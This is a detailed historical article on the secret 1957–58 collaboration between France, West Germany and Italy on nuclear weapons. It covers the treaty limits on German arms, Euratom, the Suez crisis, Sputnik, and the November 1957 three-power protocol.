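# The Franco-German-Italian nuclear weapons collaboration of 1957–58

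## French, German and Italian nuclear options before 1957

In November 1957 France, West Germany and Italy secretly agreed to develop and produce modern weapons together, both conventional and nuclear. Historians call the collaboration F-I-G, for French-Italian-German. Charles de Gaulle stopped the nuclear part soon after he returned to power in France in June 1958, before the three states had built anything. None of them had a nuclear bomb when the collaboration began. France tested its first in February 1960, while West Germany and Italy never made one.

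France had a working reactor and trained people, and no treaty barred it from building a bomb. West Germany had stronger industry than France, but in 1954 it had promised not to make atomic weapons on its own soil. Italy was legally free to build a bomb but had almost no first-rate physicists willing to work on one.

### Two ways to get bomb material

A fission bomb needs some kilograms of a material that can sustain a fast chain reaction. Obtaining that material is most of the work of building a bomb, and in the 1950s a state could either make plutonium or enrich uranium.

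Reactors make plutonium from uranium. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. While a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Workers then dissolve the used fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, which is possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements. The extraction plant is the hardest part of this route.

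Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 per cent to about 90 per cent. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an isotope separation (enrichment) plant has to exploit a difference in mass of little more than one per cent. The established method was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push a uranium gas through porous barriers and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often. With a perfect barrier, one pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by the square root of 352/349 (the two molecular weights), or about 1.0043. The ratio is about 0.0072 in natural uranium and 9 at 90 per cent enrichment, so even in theory the process takes some 1,700 passes. Real plants needed several thousand stages and a great deal of electricity.

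France began with plutonium, which Soutou (2011), in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*, calls a simpler route than enriching uranium, even though the extraction plant was delicate. A country could start with one reactor and its own natural uranium, whereas a diffusion plant yields no weapon-grade material until a very long chain of stages is running. France had no diffusion plant in 1956, and the expense of building one is part of the reason the F-I-G plans later included a shared plant.

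Both routes also have ordinary civilian uses. Lahti (2009) points out in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that even a fairly small enrichment or reprocessing facility in a civilian programme can give a state the means to produce weapon material. A treaty that bans bombs but permits these plants therefore still allows a state to take most of the steps towards building one.

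### The McMahon Act

France had to pursue its nuclear option on its own. As Martins explains in *Deterrence*, the McMahon Act, which the US Congress passed in 1946, prohibited the American government from divulging nuclear information, even to allies. Britain lost its access despite having worked on the wartime bomb, and tested its own weapon in October 1952. The original Act excluded every country. Soutou describes it as a bar on military help to countries that did not yet have the bomb, which fits the law better after Congress amended it in 1958.

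The eventual amendment gave Britain access to American nuclear information again but excluded France. Even after the French test of 1960, Paris had no close exchange with Washington, and it began to receive some limited information only under President Nixon. Without American help, French engineers in the early 1950s had to work out plutonium chemistry, diffusion barriers and weapon design for themselves, although an ally already knew the answers.

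### France: the plutonium plan

In October 1945, de Gaulle's provisional government set up the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which ran both civil and military nuclear work. In 1952 the French parliament approved a plan to produce more than 50 kilograms of plutonium a year in three natural-uranium reactors. That would be enough for five to ten bombs a year, based on Soutou's figure of five to ten kilograms per bomb.

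Martins dates the French military nuclear programme to 1952. Soutou more cautiously writes of evident military ulterior motives, and he has a good technical argument for this view. Operators could load and unload the planned reactors while they were running, so they could remove the fuel after a short time. Fuel that stays in for long builds up plutonium-240, an isotope that splits spontaneously and can make a bomb go off too early and too weakly. Short irradiation keeps the plutonium pure enough for weapons. Someone who wanted only electricity would have had little reason to value this feature. Although the design suited bomb-making, in 1952 no French government had yet decided to build a bomb.

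France came closest to a decision on nuclear weapons under the prime minister, Pierre Mendès-France. On 26 December 1954 he met ministers, officers and CEA officials, and they favoured preparatory work on a bomb and a nuclear submarine. No formal decision was signed, and how far Mendès-France had committed himself remained disputed. But the CEA acted as if it had been told to proceed, and within days it had set up an office for weapons work under the neutral name "general studies".

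The plutonium was to come from Marcoule, on the Rhône. G1, the smallest of its three reactors, started up in January 1956, while G2 and G3 were still under construction. By the end of that year, just after the Suez crisis, the armed forces and the CEA had agreed in writing to prepare for a test explosion. France was thus a few years from a plutonium bomb, with or without partners, but much further from producing highly enriched uranium.

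### The 500-gram limit

In May 1952 France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, a common army with German units in it. For two years it seemed that the treaty might keep its members from building nuclear weapons. According to Soutou, it forbade any member to produce more than 500 grams of plutonium a year, one per cent of the French target. At that rate, a state would have needed ten to twenty years to collect enough for a single bomb.

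The 500-gram figure dates from February 1952, when an American, British and French working party proposed that producing less than that amount of "nuclear fuel" a year should not count as contributing to atomic weapons. The proposal is attached to a secret telegram from Bonn, *The United States High Commissioner for Germany to the Department of State* (McCloy, 1952). It defined nuclear fuel as plutonium, uranium-233, uranium-235 and any uranium containing more than 2.1 per cent uranium-235, so the threshold applied to both the uranium and plutonium routes to a bomb.

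Under Article 107 of the treaty, members could produce war materiel only with a licence from the Community's executive, so "forbade" is also slightly too strong. For most members, 500 grams was the point at which they would have needed permission. West Germany faced a stricter rule. In March 1954 a British minister told the House of Commons in a written answer that "strategically exposed areas, such as Western Germany" could produce atomic weapons or weapon-grade fuel only with the unanimous approval of the Community's council (Hansard, 1954). The wording about exposure was a courtesy to West Germany. *Security Controls* (Acheson, Eden and colleagues, 1952) shows that the American, British and French foreign ministers had agreed with Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, on the text of a letter in which he would accept his country's exposed position as the reason for the restriction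 and agree not to regard it as discrimination.

French supporters of a bomb objected even to needing permission. Soutou explains that European treaties rested on equal rights, so France could bind Germany only by binding itself. He considers the plutonium clause one of the essential, and least known, reasons why the French National Assembly rejected the treaty on 30 August 1954. That may well be true of the people who knew about the clause, but Lahti explains the vote without it, citing American pressure, a growing French impression that the Community was a tool of American policy, and fear that a European army would encourage American troops to go home. It would be hard to show that the clause influenced many votes.

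### What West Germany promised

The defeat left the Western powers without a plan for arming West Germany, and they improvised one within two months. Nine governments met in London in late September and signed the Paris Agreements on 23 October 1954. These treaties brought West Germany into NATO and into the Western European Union (WEU), a new seven-state body that was to supervise limits on German arms.

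Adenauer accepted the nuclear limit in a declaration that committed the Federal Republic "not to manufacture in its territory any atomic weapons", chemical weapons or biological weapons. The official English text is in the UK Treaty Series' *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955). The other WEU members recorded their agreement, which made his one-sided declaration part of a treaty. Adenauer also gave up long-range missiles, large warships and strategic bombers, but the WEU Council could relax these further limits, though not the atomic ban, by a two-thirds vote if NATO's supreme commander asked for it.

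The undertaking covered only manufacture on German territory, not possession, import, use or manufacture in another country. It also left research free. The attached definition included nuclear fuel, down to uranium with just over 2.1 per cent uranium-235, but excluded all equipment and substances used for civilian purposes or for scientific, medical and industrial research. The ban applied to factories only if they were "earmarked solely" for weapons, whereas the Defence Community treaty, Lahti notes, had covered those that served mainly for weapons. Inspection was weak on the same points. The WEU's arms control agency was to inspect finished items and components, not processes, and could work only on the mainland of Europe.

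Adenauer had promised more in a letter of 27 May 1952, which the same written answer in Hansard summarises. He undertook to bring in laws against developing, producing or possessing atomic weapons, and against importing or making nuclear fuel in more than very small quantities. His promise of October 1954 no longer covered development, possession or imports.

| | Defence Community terms, 1952 | Paris Agreements, 1954 |
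|---|---|---|
| Making atomic weapons in West Germany | Only with unanimous approval of the Community's council | Banned |
| Possessing them | Adenauer promised a law against it | Not banned |
| Nuclear fuel | 500 grams a year as the threshold | No limit for civilian use or research |
| France | Needed a licence above the threshold | Free to produce; WEU vote on stocks |

Lahti finds no sign in the American records that the narrower text came from German cunning, as some writers have hinted, or from hasty drafting, as others have claimed. The three Western powers' plans had included a ban on manufacture in Germany since 1950. On 1 October John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, suggested that Adenauer give up making the weapons on the Defence Community list. Adenauer offered his declaration the next day, and Dulles praised it as statesmanship. The United States also had a reason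 not to ask for more, because it wanted to station its own nuclear weapons in West Germany. Imports seemed a remote danger because American law prohibited the export of nuclear weapons and France had none to sell.

West Germany also made a side promise that for two years it would build no civilian reactor above 10 megawatts and would keep its stocks of nuclear material small. No one was to verify this, and German plans did not exceed these limits anyway. If the 10 megawatts referred to heat output, a natural-uranium reactor of that size running all year would make roughly three kilograms of plutonium, which is less than a bomb's worth but about six times the old limit.

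Members of the British parliament noticed almost at once that West Germany's ban on making atomic weapons did not cover possessing them. In November 1954 Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, told the Commons that any plan to equip German forces with atomic weapons would need the unanimous approval of NATO's council (Hansard, 1954). Sydney Silverman, a Labour member, then asked him to confirm that, apart from the ban on manufacture, West Germany was as free as any other member to hold and use such weapons. Eden replied by praising the exchange of information on armaments. The three powers did not agree on the answer. Lahti reports that in the spring of 1955 the French government held that the decision belonged to the WEU, by unanimity, while the US government wanted no such control in NATO and tried to keep the subject out of public view until the treaties were ratified.

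### Adenauer's second thoughts

In his 1966 memoirs, Adenauer claimed that the renunciation had been conditional from the start. He wrote that Dulles had walked up to him in London and said aloud that the declaration of course held only *rebus sic stantibus*, the legal doctrine that a treaty binds only while circumstances stay broadly the same. Geppert and Löttel (2025) note in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen* that Johann Adolf von Kielmansegg, Adenauer's interpreter and military adviser at the meeting, remembered no such remark on that occasion. They also find no mention of the reservation in what Adenauer told parliament and his party in October 1954. He told his party that a hydrogen bomb cost ten million dollars and that West Germany obviously could not make one.

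The reservation first appears in the records on 20 July 1956. After reports that the United States meant to cut its conventional forces and rely more on nuclear ones, Adenauer told his cabinet that if the whole free world changed its armaments, the German obligation would have to be seen in that light. On 5 October he said that West Germany should use Euratom, the European atomic community then under negotiation, to gain as fast as possible the ability to make nuclear weapons itself. The minutes of the 19 December cabinet meeting exist in two versions. An extract that the defence ministry copied in January 1957 records him speaking of a demand to produce nuclear weapons in the Federal Republic. Nine days after the copy was made, the chancellor's office asked everyone who held the minutes to exchange that page, and the official version lacks the remark.

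Adenauer made these striking remarks in cabinet two years after the Paris Agreements, some of them against the objections of his own ministers, but West Germany had no weapons programme. Geppert and Löttel doubt that he ever had a settled wish for a German bomb. They do find that from the mid-1950s he feared that going without one would leave the country permanently dependent on others, above all on the United States.

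### Italy: free to build, with few builders

The peace treaty of 1947 forbade Italy to possess, construct or test atomic weapons. In 1951 Italy and its NATO allies agreed to cancel the treaty's military clauses. Nuti (2011) writes in *Italy's Nuclear Choices* that no formal restrictions on Italian rearmament remained after that. Italy joined the WEU in 1954 on the same day as West Germany, but made no declaration like Adenauer's. Like France, it was therefore one of the members that had "not given up the right" to atomic weapons, in the words of the UK Treaty Series text. Once production in those states had gone beyond the experimental stage, the WEU Council would decide by majority vote how large a stock they could hold on the European mainland.

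Italy's obstacle was a shortage of leading physicists willing to work on weapons. Enrico Fermi's school in Rome had done some of the best nuclear physics of the 1930s, but Fermi had left, and his student Edoardo Amaldi led the group that stayed. In 1941 Amaldi and his colleagues stopped all nuclear research for fear of being asked to work on weapons. After the war he was willing to help the defence ministry study protection against nuclear attack, but little else. Soldiers and scientists argued through 1950 and 1951 over who should control a joint research commission, and ended up with separate bodies, the civilian CNRN in 1952 and the military CAMEN in 1955. Nuti concludes that any Italian weapons work would have fallen to second-rate scientists, with the country's leading physicists opposed to it.

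In 1952 the Italian armed forces were so short of good advice that they lent an army site on the beach at Nettuno, near Rome, to an amateur named Ubaldo Loschi. He proposed to set off a thermonuclear explosion with electromagnetic waves, which would save the cost of an atomic bomb as detonator, but he produced no explosion.

### NATO's nuclear turn

These partly open options mattered more once nuclear weapons became central to European defence under President Eisenhower. From 1954 NATO planned on massive retaliation, the threat to answer a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons, and it planned to use American tactical nuclear arms to make up for the divisions that the allies could not afford. The United States kept control of the weapons and of the decision to fire them.

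As early as December 1953, Massimo Magistrati, one of Italy's most senior diplomats, wrote that only countries with access to nuclear weapons would ultimately make the alliance's crucial decisions. Rome usually dealt with this problem by seeking closer ties with the United States. In 1955 it accepted a US force in northern Italy, knowing that the unit might have tactical nuclear weapons, and agreed to treat their arrival as routine. Judging by Nuti's account, Italy wanted parity with the other West European countries more than it wanted the bomb itself, and joining another country's arrangement could serve that purpose.

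Adenauer's worry was more directly military, since any war would start on German soil. If the Americans reduced their troops, West Germany would supply much of the infantry for a nuclear war directed by others, and he insisted that German soldiers have weapons as modern as their allies'. France's grievance was older. It considered itself a great power, but Britain, its equal in the occupation of Germany, had tested a bomb in 1952, while American law denied French engineers nuclear information. Soutou writes that French leaders were still obsessed by the defeat of 1940 and came to equate having nuclear weapons with national independence.

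## First soundings and the Franco-German arms agreement, 1954 to summer 1957

Some French officers were looking for partners before their government had decided whether to build a national bomb. In 1954 General Clément Blanc and other senior officers proposed a European atomic force that would rely on French and German science and money, with no role for Italy. Italy became involved at the end of that year, according to Massimiliano Moretti's chapter in Bini and Londero's *Nuclear Italy* (2017), which reconstructs the early contacts from Italian diplomatic papers.

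### Mendès-France's arms pool

In December 1954 advisers to Pierre Mendès-France told Pietro Quaroni, the Italian ambassador in Paris, that the prime minister wanted a European arms pool, a new body through which the WEU states would choose, order and make their weapons together. France, West Germany and Italy would form its core, and it might cover only three sectors, "atomic, electronic, aviation". The advisers said bluntly that Italy had to take part, whatever its limitations, because they considered talks between France and Germany alone inconceivable. The National Assembly had rejected a European army that included Germans only a few months earlier, which helps explain why a third member looked useful.

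Mendès-France did hope for one Italian contribution, that of Enrico Fermi, whom he wanted to bring back to Europe. Quaroni reported this wish to Rome on 10 December, but Fermi had died on 28 November. Moretti could not establish when Mendès-France had expressed it.

Over the next two months Quaroni tried to work out what the French really wanted. He came to think that Mendès-France meant to revive the Defence Community in a smaller form, as the beginning of a European "Third Force". The three countries would equip themselves with atomic and thermonuclear bombs, the associated electronics, and the aircraft or missiles to carry them. Quaroni called this "terribly illusory", because he thought it out of reach for at least twenty years, though he allowed that something might come of pooling "the resources and the brains of the three countries". His estimate was too pessimistic for France alone,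 which tested a fission bomb five years later and a thermonuclear one in 1968, but it was closer to right for the three countries working together.

The French government's *Mémorandum du gouvernement français sur la standardisation et la production des armements* (1955), dated 3 January and marked top secret, proposed a wider and more mundane scheme to France's allies: an armaments agency for the whole WEU. Each year the agency would draw up a common production programme for the forces that members had assigned to NATO, and would place or approve the orders. Members could make other armaments only for export or for forces outside NATO, and only under the agency's supervision. They would need its prior approval to add arms-making capacity on the European mainland. For example, a state that had helped choose a standard tank could not then build or buy a different one for its own army, and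 it would have no first claim on producing a model it had proposed.

These rules applied to every member, so they would have put German arms factories under supervision without singling Germany out. They also suited France, because the common programme would not have covered a bomb for French forces outside NATO. Only eight days earlier, Mendès-France had held his meeting on preparing a national bomb.

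Decisions would need two-thirds of the votes in the WEU's council of ministers. If each of the seven members had one vote, a programme would need five votes, so any three members, such as France, West Germany and Italy, could block it. The French also suggested a college of commissioners who would not answer to their own governments. They admitted that all this involved a very large transfer of powers and proposed a trial period, ending by 31 December 1956, in which government representatives would take the decisions in two committees.

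The full agency never came into being. Mendès-France's government fell in February 1955, and the WEU settled for a Standing Armaments Committee with no power to forbid anything. The French plan had included a minor provision that anticipated later events, under which the agency would encourage new production facilities that two or more governments set up together.

### Euratom's exemption for the bomb

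The next French attempt to tie Germany in was civilian. Early in 1955 the CEA hoped for British help with an isotope separation plant, but London broke off the talks on 4 February because the United States had vetoed nuclear cooperation with France, as Segers recounts in *Zwischen Pax Americana und Pakt Atomica* (2006). A European partner now looked more attractive. In a note of 14 April, officials in the French foreign ministry argued that a European atomic community could, in the long run, keep Germany from pursuing atomic work on its own. They added that, in the short run, French and German industry might both gain from limited cooperation in a few fields, such as isotope separation.

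The community became Euratom, which France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries negotiated between 1955 and early 1957. The negotiators at first expected members to give up military atomic work altogether, but France refused. In September 1955 Antoine Pinay, the French foreign minister, privately told Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian who led the talks, that parliament would never accept a community that hindered military development.

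Spaak then suggested a five-year moratorium on making and testing bombs. This would have cost France little, since it expected to need about five years to build one anyway. Even that proved unnecessary. In July 1956 the new prime minister, Guy Mollet, assured the National Assembly that Euratom would be no obstacle to the military programme, because France would carry out no test before January 1961. The deputies backed the project by 332 votes to 181, and the moratorium clause disappeared. (France tested eleven months before Mollet's date.)

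Under the final bargain Euratom would own the fissile material of all six members and check how they used it, but its controls would not cover material meant for weapons. Soutou notes that the French government had only to tell Brussels the quantities, and that it seems not to have done even that. On paper the exemption was open to all six, but it was much less useful to West Germany because of its promise of 1954.

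Franz Josef Strauss, whom Adenauer had made minister for atomic affairs in October 1955, fought hard against the plan for Euratom. He objected in public to its monopoly over the supply of nuclear material, which he thought socialist, but Spaak believed Strauss's real complaint was France's privileged position. Strauss told the Americans that without Britain, Euratom would consist of five blind men and a half-blind one, by which he meant France.

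Bonn needed a better reason to agree, and Segers argues that Paris held out arms cooperation as one. On 17 September 1956 Maurice Faure, the French state secretary for foreign affairs, discussed Euratom with Adenauer and his foreign minister, Heinrich von Brentano. At the end of the conversation, Faure remarked that the Paris Agreements forbade Germany to produce atomic weapons but not to possess them. He said that Germany too would have to have them if political developments required it.

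Faure's remark was well timed, because reports of American troop cuts had unsettled Adenauer in July. The reports concerned a plan by Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the American joint chiefs of staff. Adenauer feared that German soldiers without nuclear weapons would be *Schlachtvieh*, cattle for slaughter. He answered Faure by talking about Radford, and Faure repeated that France wanted closer cooperation in arms production. Twelve days later Mollet and Adenauer announced that they would look into a European armaments community.

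Segers concludes that Adenauer accepted the French version of Euratom mainly because he wanted atomic weapons for West Germany. Geppert and Löttel doubt that he had a settled wish for a German bomb. Segers also gives other reasons for Adenauer's decision. American diplomats and German officials in the existing European institutions had been pressing Bonn for months to accept the supply monopoly, and by 3 November the cabinet had done so with conditions. The French hints about weapons probably helped persuade him, but it is hard to tell how much.

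### Suez and the meeting of 6 November 1956

Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal company in July, and by October France and Britain were planning with Israel to take the canal back by force. On 25 October the French government decided to help Israel build a reactor and a plutonium extraction plant, though the foreign ministry strongly opposed the decision. Soutou thinks the help was obviously given in return for Israel's part in the invasion. The Mollet government was therefore willing to share the most sensitive part of the plutonium route for a political purpose before it had agreed anything with Germany.

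British and French paratroops landed in Egypt on 5 November. The same day, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to both governments. He asked the British how they would fare if stronger states attacked them with modern weapons, and warned Mollet of a third world war. Adenauer learned of the letters on the night train to Paris, where he was due to see Mollet. He had his ambassador ask whether the French still wanted him to come, and they said yes. When the talks began on the morning of 6 November, the French government seriously thought that Soviet missiles might hit Paris.

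Adenauer told Mollet that the moment had come for the West Europeans to unite "contre l'Amérique". He asked whether the United States would intervene if the Russians attacked France and Britain. The French ambassador in Washington put the question to the American government and got an evasive reply. That afternoon Anthony Eden, by then the British prime minister, told Mollet that he had already accepted the American demand for a ceasefire. Adenauer advised the French to do the same. "And now we must make Europe," he added, according to the memoirs of Christian Pineau, the French foreign minister.

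The two leaders then approved compromises on Euratom and the Common Market that their officials had drafted. They also discussed arms. The French proposed closer cooperation in military production and supply, and the Germans suggested preparing the measures jointly and then presenting them to the other WEU members. A report on this discussion is in a file that Isenbergh (1957), the special assistant for atomic energy at the American embassy in Paris, sent to Washington the following August.

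A French memorandum went further and called for a bilateral technical committee to take charge of military research and development. Moretti writes that Adenauer's only doubt was "what are we going to do for Italy?" Moretti places the memorandum at almost the same time as the Euratom settlement, but Segers cites an earlier French memorandum on arms cooperation, dated 25 September, among the papers officials gathered for Mollet before the visit. By 3 November the French ambassador in Bonn had told Adenauer of the plans and found him very friendly to them. So Paris had its proposal ready before the crisis broke. Suez gave both governments a strong reason to act on it, because it showed them that the United States might side against its allies even under a Soviet nuclear threat.

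France also had practical reasons for wanting German partners. Soutou points to Germany's lead in chemistry and precision machine tools, which matter for separating plutonium and building an enrichment plant. After 1945 the French had employed enough German scientists and engineers to know that the Reich's nuclear work had gone further than most people still think. The partners would also pay part of the cost.

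### The Colomb-Béchar and Baden-Baden texts

Strauss became defence minister in October 1956. In mid-January 1957 he toured French research sites in western France and North Africa with a group of senior officers. One of them, General Adolf Heusinger, said they wanted to see which installations the two countries might use together. The Germans were reportedly most interested in anti-aircraft missiles, a new tank and anti-tank weapons.

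On 17 January Strauss and the French defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, signed their agreement at Colomb-Béchar, the test base in the Algerian desert. The French plan of 1955 had called for the WEU's armaments agency to be fully operating from the start of that month.

France and Germany had NATO circulate a short English and French text in February, and a copy is in Isenbergh's file. The ministers agreed to do the following:

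- set up a small committee of "not more than fifteen officers and technicians" to identify fields for joint research and experimental work
- keep NATO's Defence Production Committee informed of any special arrangements that they made
- invite all NATO members that wished to do so to join those arrangements.

A committee of fifteen could plan joint work but could hardly carry it out, and the text covered research and trials but did not mention production. The duty to report applied only to special arrangements that the two countries had "entered into", so they could explore a project for months before they had to tell NATO. Other allies were likewise invited to join an arrangement only once it existed, and the text gave them no seat on the committee that would decide what to arrange.

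The secret version was broader. In the passage Raflik quotes in *Le contrôle des armements* (2016), the ministers aimed at close cooperation in "military concepts and armaments" and undertook to coordinate their scientific, technical and industrial resources. Industrial resources are needed for production, which the NATO text had left out. Raflik writes that the protocol was very general and covered all military programmes, including the atomic field. Moretti writes more cautiously that it "obliquely implied" possible nuclear cooperation.

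Neither historian quotes a clause about atomic weapons, and the agreement most likely covered the atomic field because the ministers had not excluded it. If so, it would be a mistake to date a Franco-German agreement on a bomb to January 1957. The ministers had agreed on a framework broad enough to include one if they later chose.

Far less is known about the Baden-Baden protocol, which the two countries signed on 6 June 1957. Moretti cites it alongside Colomb-Béchar as a text that hinted at nuclear military cooperation, but does not give its terms. The American embassy's chronology of Franco-German arms contacts, which runs to the end of July, has no entry for it. Bourgès-Maunoury's move from defence minister to prime minister that month made the politics more favourable to cooperation.

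German officials were fairly open with Italian diplomats. They said that the French government was "especially" interested in "research in the field of nuclear weapons", and they seemed anxious for other countries to take part. Moretti's source is an Italian dispatch of 13 February, so Rome knew of the French interest less than a month after Colomb-Béchar. Bonn may have felt that a third member would make the arrangement look less like a way round the Paris Agreements, though it had been asking for wider participation since November.

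### What London and Washington made of it

The British heard of the talks and asked the French about them. Bourgès-Maunoury replied that a small committee was considering joint work on such things as guided weapons and light tanks. This did not reassure the Foreign Office. On 19 February the American embassy in London reported that a British official was frankly apprehensive about future German arms production and wanted to know what Washington thought. A week later the embassy set out three British worries in more detail.

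The largest British worry was Germany's weight in the partnership. The Foreign Office expected the Germans to become the more influential partner and thought the real danger would come in about ten years. By then, it expected, Germany would have weapons from the joint research and would have got round its undertaking not to develop atomic, biological and chemical weapons of its own. Because that undertaking was narrowly worded, this route was largely legal. The British remedy was to draw both countries into wider cooperation under the WEU or NATO.

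That remedy raised the second worry. If Britain joined a European research scheme, its partners would expect it to share what it knew, and much of that was American information that Washington did not want to give to other allies on the same terms. The British also thought the Soviet Union might feel threatened if West Germany came close to acquiring nuclear weapons outside the general European defence effort.

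Raflik notes that the British also resented cooperation developing outside the WEU, but in the same year they decided to withdraw forces they had promised to keep on the continent, arguing that their nuclear weapons were a sufficient contribution. This cannot have helped them persuade Bonn and Paris to rely on the wider alliance.

Britain responded by opening bilateral talks with each country, hoping they would grow into a three-way arrangement. On 23 May Strauss met Duncan Sandys, the British defence minister, in London. In their communiqué, printed in Hansard, they agreed that until there was a satisfactory disarmament agreement, preventing war would require both American and British strategic weapons and strong shield forces on the continent. Two weeks later Germany signed the Baden-Baden protocol with France. By the end of July Britain and Germany had a joint steering committee on defence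 research, but there was still no three-way arrangement.

The American embassy in Paris was much calmer. The British warning of 26 February was the first mention of possible nuclear projects that the embassy could later find in its records. The embassy responded with a telegram to Washington on 1 March, saying that it saw no justification for linking Franco-German weapons work with the fourth-country problem, the spread of nuclear weapons beyond the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. It had no indication that the French were helping the Germans to produce atomic weapons or would contemplate doing so. It recommended American support for the joint programme on military, economic and political grounds.

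On the same day, the embassy sent a second telegram that is hard to reconcile with the first. In this one, it reported the French defence minister as saying that nothing prevented the two countries from having restricted items made in France, testing them jointly in Algeria and stocking them in both countries. Restricted items were the kinds of weapon that Germany could not freely make at home. The minister added that the programme excluded atomic materials.

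This described exactly how Germany could obtain forbidden weapons without breaking its word. For missiles it was probably just a practical plan. But the same reasoning works equally well for an atomic bomb, and the only obstacle was the minister's assurance about atomic materials, which his government could withdraw at any time. The embassy reported the assurance and does not seem to have asked how long it would last. The Italians had heard about the French interest in nuclear weapons research more than two weeks earlier. That did not prove an offer to Germany, but it was the kind of indication the embassy said it lacked.

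Washington returned to the subject on 23 July, when Robert Schaetzel, who worked on atomic energy in the State Department, asked Isenbergh for a report. The embassy's memorandum of 8 August was more careful than its telegram of 1 March. It recorded an agreement for joint research "and perhaps production" of advanced weapons, and conceded that the Germans might be able to evade the Paris Agreements "with the connivance of the French". According to the memorandum, American policy was not to oppose the collaboration, although an exchange of atomic data among WEU countries would cause serious problems.

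William Trueheart, who passed the memorandum on inside the embassy, suggested checking whether the political section still thought French help for a German bomb improbable. Two months after the Baden-Baden protocol, Isenbergh asked John Emmerson, the head of that section, who knew of no reason to conclude otherwise.

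## The secret three-power protocol of November 1957

In August 1957 the head of the political section at the American embassy in Paris still knew of no reason to expect French help for a German bomb. That autumn the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit and France got a new government. By the end of November the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy had signed a secret protocol on arms cooperation. It covered conventional weapons and, in a phrase quoted in *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence*, "military applications of atomic energy".

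### Sputnik and the American guarantee

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The rocket that carried the satellite was a version of the R-7, which Soviet engineers had designed to deliver a thermonuclear warhead to another continent. Many people in the West had not believed Moscow when it announced a long-range test of the missile in August, but the launch of Sputnik made the claim hard to doubt.

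NATO's strategy of massive retaliation depended on an American president being willing to fight a nuclear war over an attack on Europe. That was easier to believe while the Soviet Union had little means of hitting American cities in return. With intercontinental missiles, it could force the president to choose between losing part of Europe and risking New York. According to *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence*, many Europeans feared that Washington would accept a nuclear war limited to Europe and hold back the strategic forces based in the United States. West Germany, where the fighting would begin, would face total war even if the conflict stayed within Europe.

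The danger was still some way off, as the first R-7s entered service only around the end of the decade. The Soviet Union never had more than a handful of launchers for them. But France did not expect to have a bomb before about 1960 either, and a joint project would take longer, so it made sense for the three governments to judge the guarantee as it would stand in the early 1960s.

Sputnik intensified France's long-standing complaint about the McMahon Act. On 25 October President Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, responded to the satellite with a joint declaration that Eisenhower would ask Congress to change the law so that American scientists could work closely with those of Britain and "other friendly countries". France could hope to be included but had no promise of it, and it was not included when Congress changed the law in 1958.

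Adenauer had worried about American reliability since the reports of troop cuts in July 1956, and Sputnik gave him another reason to worry. The best evidence for the Italians' motives comes from January 1958, when the American embassy in Rome was reporting to Washington on the three countries' plans. Moretti's chapter in Bini and Londero uses the embassy's telegrams to trace the countries' shared wish for warheads to a feeling that the American guarantee was unreliable. Italian officials had some reason to tell the Americans this, since it put the blame on Washington, but the explanation fits what Italian diplomats had been writing since 1953.

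Moretti calls the shock of Sputnik the final straw, which seems about right. France and West Germany had already signed two arms agreements in 1957, and French ministers had been hinting to Adenauer about nuclear weapons for over a year. Sputnik helps explain why the hints led to a signed text within two months.

### Three weeks in November

Félix Gaillard became prime minister of France on 6 November. He knew the subject well, because as a junior minister he had been responsible for the plutonium plan of 1952. His defence minister was Jacques Chaban-Delmas, a follower of de Gaulle. Christian Pineau stayed on as foreign minister, and Maurice Faure as his state secretary.

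Within days the new government quarrelled with its two main allies. On 14 November the United States and Britain announced that they would send small arms to Tunisia, independent since the previous year. France was fighting a war in neighbouring Algeria and feared that the arms would reach the rebels there. Although the dispute did not concern nuclear weapons, it made French ministers more inclined to think that the Americans and British made decisions together without France.

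At about the same time, Gaillard's cabinet held a closed meeting on nuclear policy. According to Moretti, who draws on Soutou's earlier research, ministers envisaged that France would consider producing nuclear weapons with German and Italian money and scientific help if the United States and Britain kept discriminating against their partners.

The condition applied only to the collaboration with Germany and Italy. The French armed forces and the CEA had agreed a year earlier to prepare a national test, and that work was going ahead regardless of American policy. The cabinet also seems to have left the condition vague. It is unclear how much American help would have counted as an end to discrimination, or whether help for France alone would have been enough. If so, the United States could have ended the partnership offered to Germany and Italy by helping only France.

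On 16 November Faure took the proposal to Adenauer. In September 1956 he had merely remarked to Adenauer that the Paris Agreements did not forbid Germany to possess atomic weapons. Now he spoke for a government that had discussed making them together. Adenauer responded favourably, and the speed of what followed suggests that he set no conditions that needed much negotiation. He was in a strong position at home after winning an absolute majority in the September 1957 election, but he could not easily have made the offer public. In April eighteen leading German physicists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, had declared that they would take no part in making, testing or using atomic weapons.

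Strauss and Chaban-Delmas reached what Moretti calls a comprehensive agreement a few days later. They would cooperate closely on the joint production of aircraft and missiles and take a common approach to nuclear research. On 20 November Pineau informed the French ambassador in Bonn, and also the one in Rome, because the French and Germans meant to bring in Italy. The Italian defence minister, Paolo Emilio Taviani, signed the three-power text within about a week.

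In Moretti's judgement, France and West Germany would most probably have gone ahead without Italy, but they preferred to include it. The French were especially attracted by what Pietro Quaroni, the Italian ambassador in Paris, called "Fermi's heritage". Little of it was left to share, because Fermi was dead and his former colleagues in Rome were unwilling to work on weapons. Taviani told the Americans that Italy's part was mainly to supply political "ballast".

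### The date of the protocol

Historians disagree about when the three ministers signed the protocol. The official edition of French diplomatic papers dates it 25 November 1957, and *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence* gives that as the day of signature. Moretti writes that the ministers signed in Rome on 28 November, but cites the French document dated 25 November.

Both dates could be right. Perhaps officials settled the text on the 25th and the ministers signed it in Rome three days later, leaving the original date at the top. Or the ministers may have signed it on the 25th and merely confirmed it in Rome. The first explanation seems more likely, because Moretti knew the date on the document and still chose the later one, but it is a guess. On either date, the ministers signed after the Franco-German agreement and before NATO's heads of government met in Paris in mid-December.

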